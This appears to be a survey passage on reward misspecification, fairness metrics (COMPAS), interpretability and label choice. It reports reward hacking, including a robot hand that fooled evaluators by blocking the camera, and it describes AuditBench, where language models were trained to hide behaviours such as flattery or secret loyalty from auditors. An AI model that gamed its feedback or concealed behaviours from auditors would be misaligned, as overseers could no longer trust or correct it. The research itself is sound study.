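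They tested the method on simulated maps. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each square. It still ran into lava less often than a robot that optimized its reward as written. The task became much harder when Alice's reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The method also reduced a simple form of reward hacking that arose when two sensors gave matching readings during training but different ones afterwards.

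A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They hoped the robot could ask Alice questions instead, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that approach. They also assumed that Alice's mistakes follow a simple random pattern and left systematic bias to future work. The clinic's records were systematically biased because they understated need in only one group.

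*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a 2024 survey, still lists the method as a family of techniques and describes it as eliminating reward hacking, but experiments on small maps do not support a claim that strong.

### Learning from comparisons

Other researchers trained agents without a written reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes their method as a special case of the cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences.

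The agent starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving every moment a reward. If the rewards in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If two clips have predicted reward totals of 3 and 2, for instance, the chance that the person prefers the first is estimated at 73 per cent. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to fit the person's choices, while the agent learns to maximise its predicted reward. The person compares new clips throughout, especially those for which several copies of the predictor give conflicting predictions.

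On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons from people, the agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro, a driving game, because the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, it never got past the first level. Agents also learned behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant result.

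The learned reward was still a proxy, and agents exploited its weaknesses. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies of repeated moves. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduced this problem because people could rate the odd behaviour lower when it appeared.

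That remedy works only if people can see what is wrong. OpenAI reports that in another task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to help the evaluators judge depth. The agent had followed the feedback correctly, but the evaluators had approved behaviour that they would not have approved from another angle.

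It is also unclear whose preferences the system learned. For most of the benchmark tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description written by the researchers before comparing the clips, so they were passing on the researchers' wishes. When real feedback worked less well than simulated feedback, Christiano and colleagues listed inconsistency between contractors as a possible cause. Treating inconsistency as a flaw in the feedback makes sense for Pong, where everyone agrees on the aim, but it would be strange if people disagreed about what a good outcome was.

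### Collecting the failures

By 2018 alignment researchers had many examples like the boat and the hand. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small artificial environments to measure such failures. Each had a reward that the agent could see and a hidden performance function that recorded whether the agent behaved as its designers intended. When an agent earned a high reward but performed poorly, the researchers could see the gap between the reward and the intended behavior directly, because in a toy world designers can write down both quantities.

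In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, one of the DeepMind researchers who made the gridworlds, listed about 30 published cases of what she called specification gaming, a term that covers reward hacking and similar behaviour by evolutionary algorithms. Readers later contributed about 20 more. The cases had different causes. In the boat race the designers had chosen the wrong score, while an agent playing Qbert found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points.

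Krakovna found that people who heard about one case tended to say that the designer could just close the loophole. A list of fifty cases makes that answer less convincing, because each loophole looks obvious only afterwards. But the list can't show how common the problem is, because it includes only failures and nobody kept a matching list of agents that did what their designers wanted.

### COMPAS

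The fairness community's standard example became COMPAS, a tool used in Florida courts to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from Broward County for 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk", because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, labelled those scores medium or high.

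| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, lower risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, lower risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had rated higher risk. For Black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had rated lower risk, and it was higher for white defendants.

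Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. It compared the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated higher risk who were arrested again, and found no bias against Black defendants. In ProPublica's own figures, the higher-risk rating was wrong for 37 per cent of the Black defendants who received it and 41 per cent of the white defendants. ProPublica answered that the tool might look unbiased to judges, who were its main customers, but not to the defendants it wrongly classified. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to be arrested again, while a defendant who will not be arrested again wants to know the chance of being rated higher risk anyway.

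Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, so the choice of cut-off did not create the disparity.

ProPublica also made mistakes. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* claimed that among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. It based this on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a score should change a prior estimate of risk. The ratio was larger for white defendants, but their starting risk was lower, and the table shows that a smaller share of those with higher scores were arrested again. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had raised the overall rate of new arrests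 from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error affects the predictive values but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the two tests conflict

Both sides could be right about the numbers because they had used different definitions of fairness. Chouldechova set out these definitions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Predictive parity, which Northpointe defended, requires the same PPV in each group above a chosen cut-off. ProPublica's test required the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group. Chouldechova calls this error rate balance and links it to equalised odds, which Hardt and two colleagues introduced in 2016.

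Whether a tool can pass both tests depends on the base rate, *p*, which is the share of a group that has the outcome. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the whole group. If FPR is the false positive rate, it wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)FPR. Among everyone it flags, the ratio of wrong to right must be (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, because that is what PPV means. So

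(1 − *p*)FPR = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × *p*(1 − FNR),

and dividing by 1 − *p* gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, two groups of 1,200 people might both have a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35. If 600 people in the first group and 300 in the second are actual positives, the false positive rates are about 43% and 14%.

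| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 600 | 480 |
| Of these, flagged (65%) | 390 | 312 |
| All flagged people, if 60% are correct | 650 | 520 |
| Wrongly flagged | 260 | 208 |
| People without a new arrest | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 43 per cent and keep its PPV at 0.6, but only if the tool flagged 97.5 per cent of the people in that group who were later rearrested. The false negative rates would then be 35 per cent for the first group and 2.5 per cent for the second, so the inequality would shift from false positives to false negatives. In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so any tool with equal predictive values would have had unequal error rates.

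These differences matter if courts act on the scores. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives defendants a longer penalty when the tool rates them high risk. If that penalty were one year longer, the error rates ProPublica reported would mean that Black defendants who were not rearrested served about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who were not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had reached a similar conclusion without using a cut-off. They required scores to be calibrated in each group. They also required people who had the outcome to have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and people who did not have it to have the same average score, *x*, in both. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or *x*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1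 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, this can hold for two different base rates only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means prediction is perfect.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the fairness conditions can all be approximately met only when the data come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction. The result applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms. They did not recommend one condition over another, and the mathematics provides no basis for choosing, so someone has to decide which kind of error matters more in a particular court.

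### Fairness constraints

Once people have chosen a condition, engineers can build it into training. The usual objective, which penalises the model's mistakes, is known as the loss. A fairness constraint tells the training algorithm to find the lowest loss among models whose error rates differ between groups by no more than a set amount. Alternatively, the designer can add a penalty and minimise

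loss + λ × (gap between the groups' false positive rates),

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to narrow the gap.

Suppose one model is wrong about 30 per cent of people and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while another is wrong about 33 per cent and has a gap of 5. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.32 and 0.335, so training favours the more accurate model. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.40 and 0.355, so it favours the more equal one. The switch happens at λ = 0.2. In choosing λ, the designer has to judge how many extra mistakes to accept in return for distributing them more fairly.

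A false positive rate is also difficult to optimise directly. It is calculated by counting people, so a tiny change in a model's parameters usually leaves it the same and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Engineers often replace it with a smoother quantity that is easier to optimise, but that quantity is another proxy. Hardt and colleagues avoided retraining by adjusting a finished model's decisions separately for each group until the error rates matched.

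Neither approach changes what the model predicts. Suppose the clinic's staff treat anyone with a recorded need of 5 or more as a priority. A model that predicts the records perfectly will select A1, A2 and B1. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalised odds and any constraint based on it. Yet it selects A2, whose true need is 6, and leaves out B2, whose true need is 7. The constraint doesn't prevent this because it compares the model's decisions with the records, and the records are wrong.

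### What each side took as given

The COMPAS dispute had the same weakness. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It based this definition on Northpointe's guide, which describes the score as predicting a new "misdemeanor or felony offense". But police never learn of many offences, sometimes arrest innocent people, and may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that 61 per cent of those the tool rated likely to reoffend were later arrested, though the share who actually reoffended may have been different.

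This could also affect the impossibility results. Suppose 720 people in each group of 1,200 commit a new offence, but police arrest 600 of them in one group and 480 in the other. Both groups reoffend at the same rate, but their recorded base rates are 50 and 40 per cent. Chouldechova's identity still implies unequal error rates when reoffending is measured by arrests, even though the difference in base rates comes entirely from policing. Equalising those error rates wouldn't necessarily equalise the chance that someone who commits no offence gets a high score.

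Researchers knew that arrests were an imperfect measure of reoffending. ProPublica quoted earlier researchers who suspected that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. Kleinberg and colleagues put the word "correct" in quotation marks when they wrote about the correct answer, and Chouldechova ended her paper by discussing biased data. Barocas and Selbst had already argued that the choice of target variable could discriminate. Still, most of the criteria and constraints from this period took the chosen label as given and measured fairness against it.

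Alignment researchers doubted the stated objective, which these criteria accepted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated it as evidence of what the person wanted, and thought a machine that took it literally was making a mistake. They were much less doubtful about the person who stated it. Alice has one true reward function, the human in the cooperative game knows θ from the start, and the robot succeeds if it gives that person what they want. *Concrete Problems* came closest to considering more than one person. Amodei and colleagues wrote that side effects matter because they can harm other people, and they wanted agents to understand everyone's interests. They cited the cooperative game, which has only one human, as one way to begin.

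Neither approach would have solved the problem in the other's main example. An inverse-reward-design version of COMPAS would treat "predict new arrests" as evidence of what its designer wanted, but Northpointe, the judges and the defendants wanted different things, and the formula provides no way to choose among them. A fairness constraint would not have corrected the boat's behavior, because there were no groups to compare and the problem was the score itself.

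### Later use of the remedies

Learning from comparisons spread furthest because developers of language models used it to train chatbots. Anca Dragan, who worked on both Berkeley methods and later moved to Google DeepMind, discussed the change in an October 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Dragan (2024) said the field had stopped pretending that designers could simply write down a reward and had begun to learn rewards from people. Dragan did not think this had solved the problem, because models could still learn a reward that differed from what people wanted.

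The reason for concern had changed, though. In 2015 Dragan had worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards because it had no information that anyone valued it. By 2024 Google's language model Gemini could easily answer that the owner would probably want to keep it. Dragan now worried that a model could correctly identify what people wanted while its training pushed it towards something else, which is close to Bostrom's claim about the machine that understands its makers and still pursues the smile. Using a model's answers about what people want as the goal seemed promising, but those answers sometimes reversed when the wording of a question changed.

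Fairness constraints became part of ordinary software tools. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that began at Microsoft, lets engineers constrain a model during training to satisfy equalised odds or to select people from each group at similar rates. The engineers supply the data, group memberships and labels.

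## Explanation as a check on objectives that cannot be fully written down, 2015 to 2026

A fairness constraint limits only the errors that someone has thought to measure, and people comparing clips can correct only the behaviour they see. Other researchers wanted to show people what a model had learned so they could catch mistakes nobody had anticipated. Their standard example came from a hospital study.

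### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, meaning that when a patient who died was paired with one who survived, the networks gave the patient who died the higher risk 86 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, had an AUC of 0.77.

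In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why the project rejected the neural networks even though they were more accurate. Another method, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment greatly improved their chances. But a hospital that followed the rule might send these patients home, where they would be in much more danger.

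The project needed to predict who would die without hospital care, but the target variable in its records was who had died after whatever care they received. As with the clinic's proxy, a test on more patients from the same records would have had the same flaw.

The researchers could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the network might count pregnancy as protective without anyone knowing. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

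Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. About 11 per cent of all these patients had died. It calculates risk by adding separate terms:

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of features.

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A baseline of −2.2, for example, corresponds to a 10 per cent risk. If the asthma term were −0.3 and an asthmatic patient's other terms cancelled out, the model would predict a risk of 7.6 per cent. A doctor can look at each term as a graph, and could set the asthma term to zero, which would restore the 10 per cent, or to +0.3, which would give 13 per cent. The records contain little evidence about asthmatic patients who stayed at home, so the new value has to come from medical knowledge.

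The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease.

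Whether such patterns are mistakes depends on who uses the model. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said the unrepaired model was good for health insurers but needed repair before it could guide treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients will actually get. The insurer and the doctor would see the same asthma graph, but only the doctor would have a reason to change it.

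### Snow in the background

Many models are too complicated to read term by term. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that explains one prediction at a time and works with any classifier. To explain the label on a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out different patches at random and records how the classifier's answer changes. It then looks for a simple model, *g*, that minimises

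(how far *g* departs from the classifier near this photograph) + (how complicated *g* is).

In practice *g* is a weighted sum of a few patches, and the patches with the largest weights are the explanation. This explanation describes the classifier only near that photograph and may be wrong for other photographs.

To test whether explanations help people notice a fault, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

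Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier misidentified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
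| Mentioned snow as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment was small, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Nearly half the students already suspected that snow played a role before they saw the explanations.

Another of their experiments used a classifier with a fault that nobody had planted. It sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism and was right 94 per cent of the time on its test data, but it relied partly on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. On new web pages about the two subjects, it was right only 57 per cent of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 89 per cent on the original test and 69 per cent on the web pages. Anyone who compared the original test scores would have picked the worse classifier, but people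 without machine-learning expertise usually picked the better one after seeing explanations of both.

### Why anyone needs an explanation

At the 2016 workshop on human interpretability in New York, Zachary Lipton presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which concluded that people ask for explanations when the formal objective does not match the real consequences of using the model (Lipton, 2016). Standard tests compare a model's predictions with the labels. If that score covered everything people cared about, they would not need an explanation as well. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to optimise productivity, ethics and legality, but usually can't optimise the last two directly. Police who follow an accurate crime forecast may still keep returning to neighbourhoods they already watch too closely.

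Lipton distinguished transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which comes after the prediction. Caruana's model is transparent, while LIME produces post-hoc explanations. Simple types of model are not always transparent, since a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Developers who optimise post-hoc explanations to satisfy people also risk getting explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compared this to university admissions, where officials can attribute decisions to an applicant's "leadership" when the real cause is racial discrimination. People's satisfaction would then be another proxy, and a system could score well on it without explaining anything correctly.

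Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of the problem leaves out something important. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers who are unsure where a missile is can calculate how large their error is likely to be, but they cannot do that for a consideration they left out.

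Doshi-Velez and Kim give safety as one example of a goal that cannot be fully written down, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Ethics is another, since a lender may want to avoid discrimination without being able to define it fully, or may overlook a bias altogether. They also describe mismatched objectives, as when a clinical system chooses treatments to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep taking them. They do not think every system needs explaining. People can rely on software that sorts post by postal code, because its mistakes matter little or long experience has shown it works.

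Both communities could use this vocabulary. Doshi-Velez and Kim open by citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for safety, and for non-discrimination they cite Hardt's work on equalised odds and an article by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Lipton ends by asking researchers to ensure machine learning's "alignment with societal desiderata". But an explanation can reveal a missing consideration only to someone who would recognise it, and the two communities expected different people to read the explanations.

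### Explanations for the people affected

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts people who build a system, who may want to know whether it works as intended, with people it rejects, who may ask what they could do differently next time. Andrus and colleagues describe how fairness research widened from explaining models to include recourse (a person's ability to get a different decision) and contestability (their ability to challenge a decision).

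European law encouraged this change. Lipton expected the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, as did Doshi-Velez and Kim. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes the dispute that followed. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the regulation contained no such right, and other scholars disagreed. Wachter and Mittelstadt then worked with Chris Russell on counterfactual explanations, which tell a person the smallest change that would have led to a different decision.

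For example, a lender might add an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approve anyone who reaches 50. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 6 scores 42. She could reach 50 with 8 more in income or 4 more in savings. If the smallest change is the one with the shortest straight line between her position and an approved one, she needs 1.6 more in income and 3.2 more in savings. The advice therefore depends on how someone chooses to measure the distance.

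The calculation also leaves out how one change can cause another. If the applicant saves half of any extra income, earning 4 more will add 2 to her savings and bring her score to 50. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues therefore defined recourse as the smallest set of actions that would change the outcome, given a model of cause and effect. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses their work as an example of how to turn a person's question into an exact problem. The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the causal model, which the lender would have to build.

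Selbst and Barocas cite Berk Ustun and colleagues for the point that counterfactual explanations do not necessarily give people something they can do, unless the designer limits the explanations to possible changes. A lender might, for example, truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger, but she cannot act on that.

Recourse can also undermine the score. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their credit ratings by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them more able to repay. Advising applicants to do this would help them but make the score a worse guide to repayment, as Goodhart's law would suggest. A lender can reduce the problem by recommending only changes that improve both the score and the ability to repay, such as paying off debt, but that requires evidence about what causes people to repay.

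Selbst and Barocas thought it was worthwhile to help people obtain better decisions. Their deeper objection was that recourse takes the rule as given and makes the applicant responsible for satisfying it. If the lender's score measured creditworthiness poorly, the applicant would learn only how to raise the score. Wachter and colleagues had conceded that someone who wants to contest a decision probably needs to understand the logic behind it.

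### When a rule is clear but strange

Even a full description of a model's logic may not show whether a rule is justified. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, which people cannot understand, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow but cannot make sense of. Making a model readable solves only the first problem.

They thought the asthma and husky examples were persuasive because people already knew enough to spot the mistakes. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, and everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. If the hospital's model had instead linked skin cancer to survival, a doctor might not have known whether to delete the term or investigate it as a possible discovery.

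People can also use intuition to build a convincing story for a false claim. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been in the snow, and had to look it up. They took this as a sign that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

Other legal scholars wanted to restrict employers to features with an understandable connection to the job. Pauline Kim discussed a study that found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer. Kim would make it illegal to use a model that relies on such a connection if nobody can explain the connection and the model disadvantages a protected group. This protects applicants from accidental patterns. Selbst and Barocas replied that it would also rule out patterns that are real but hard to explain, which are often the reason for using machine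 learning.

They proposed that developers document how they built a model, including the target variable they chose, the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they faced. Suppose a lender's model uses social media data and rejects more Black applicants than white ones. Under Kim's approach, the lender would lose in court if its engineer could not explain why the data predicted default. With documentation, the engineer might be able to show that the racial disparity would have been larger without the data, in which case a ban on unexplained features would have made it worse.

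Documentation can also reveal problems that are not in the model. A predatory lender could use accurate predictions of default to find vulnerable borrowers and charge them more, and no explanation of the predictions would expose this. The GDPR already required impact assessments for high-risk data processing, but companies could keep them private. Selbst and Barocas acknowledged that companies would resist publishing such records, and suggested that courts or regulators could demand them instead. Even if a company honestly recorded a bad choice, someone else would still have to decide whether the choice was acceptable.

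In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023), Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen attacked post-hoc explanation more directly, calling it "fool's gold" for legislators who want transparency. They preferred models that people can understand from the start, and accepted that these would sometimes be less accurate.

Using a readable model may reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. On the pneumonia data, Caruana's readable model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly above the 0.849 of the best complex model. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the best complex model were practically equal. But the readable model for that task had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues examined only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Both tasks also used hospital records, whose inputs already had clear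 meanings. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that models with only five or ten features were unsuitable for text.

### Auditing a language model

Alignment researchers worried about faults that a model's ordinary answers might not reveal. A machine that behaved well only while it was weak, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, might also give misleading explanations of itself. This was one reason to study the internal activity of neural networks, which is called mechanistic interpretability. One of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, separates this activity into many features, each ideally matching a recognisable concept.

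In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help an auditor discover something that a model conceals. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secret loyalty in geopolitics. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviour, using a stronger method for half of each group.

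The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
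|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that wrote varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that chose the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a method that altered internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only text and did not examine the model's internal activity. Without the helper, the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, and it succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, no more often than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any kind of model.

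How much the tools helped depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, the best tool raised the success rate to 87 per cent, and the five internal tools raised the average from 40 to 47 per cent. For models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training, even the best tools lost most of their advantage. Developers auditing a real model for an unintended behaviour would not know which case applied.

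Studying a model's internal activity may still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues that the agent failed to use. It sometimes neglected the tool, could not tell useful results from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right guess. A stronger agent or a human expert might do better with the same tools. But a developer can rely on an audit only if the whole process works, including the auditor's judgment.

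The test was also easier than a real audit in some respects. The agent knew there was a planted behaviour to find and had ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a model that had none.

Planting the behaviours did let the researchers check the answers, which interpretability researchers had often been unable to do. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) had called for researchers to be more rigorous and to learn from the shortcomings of earlier techniques. In *AuditBench*, the researchers could clearly tell when an internal tool failed, and several tools did.

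### How to judge an explanation

By 2026 the two communities still wanted different things from explanations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that ethics papers dealt with explanations that were missing or impossible for people to act on, while safety papers concentrated on internal mechanisms, although both used post-hoc methods.

Neither had a general definition of a good explanation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines the aim as minimising a model's prediction error on the condition that a particular person can interpret the model. It describes the formal meaning of that condition as an open question and proposes a theory to answer it. Without an agreed theory, researchers often use a proxy, such as the number of terms in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people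 had validated them, but also accepted them for immature methods or where such experiments would be unethical. They considered success in trials with real users on real tasks strong evidence.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* recommends starting with what people need to know and turning that into exact requirements. These requirements may leave out something people want, just as the model's objective did. No formal test can readily show that the requirements are right, so the paper recommends that specialists from several disciplines and professions agree on them.

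## Fairness research turns to what is predicted and measured, 2018 to 2023

From about 2018, fairness researchers began to study the choice of label, which they had mostly taken as given when designing fairness constraints. They watched a company make this choice, measured the harm that a poor choice did to patients, and borrowed tests from the social sciences to catch such mistakes earlier. Some concluded that certain predictions should not guide decisions at all.

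### A chain of proxies at a car-loan business

Passi and Barocas came closest to observing the choice of what to predict as it was made. One of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American internet company and followed a project at one of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers.

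Managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them, but they disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on financeability, or whether the dealer would be able to finance the person.

Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the data scientists planned to predict which dealer would finance which person. CarCorp had processed almost two million leads that year, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain. The team therefore needed a stand-in for dealers' decisions and chose credit scores. American law prevented CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. It had only approximate ranges from other companies for about 10 per cent of its leads, and it hoped to predict the rest.

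The suppliers' credit score ranges overlapped, since one might use 451 to 500 and another 476 to 525. People in the trade believed that borrowers with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team now had to predict only whether someone's score was above or below 500. The team had redefined lead quality as financeability, then as a dealer's decision, and finally as a credit score above 500.

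Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, on both sides of the new cutoff, and models did little better than chance at separating those above it from those below. Free tax data did not help, and the team's data scientist could not tell whether commercial credit data would help unless the company bought it. The company decided not to buy the data, and the project stopped two months later. One business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling apart people with similarly poor credit, which was a problem with the last proxy and not with the original aim.

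Passi and Barocas thought neither version was clearly fairer. Matching people to dealers would have given almost everyone some chance of a loan, but it would also have reproduced the dealers' biases. The 500 line might have led dealers to consider people they had previously overlooked, but people below it might never have heard from a dealer. The team did not debate these effects and chose based on business needs, cost and the available data.

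### Cost as a stand-in for illness

CarCorp's model never went into use, so nobody could measure whom it harmed. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured this for an algorithm that American health systems already used widely. The algorithm helped health systems choose which patients with complex illnesses would get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Tools of this kind assessed about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

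Outsiders can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, predictions and objective of the one they studied, as well as patients' medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

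The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore well calibrated for cost, and a test that used cost as the label, as the algorithm did, would have found almost no bias.

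When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health instead, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26.3 per cent more active chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

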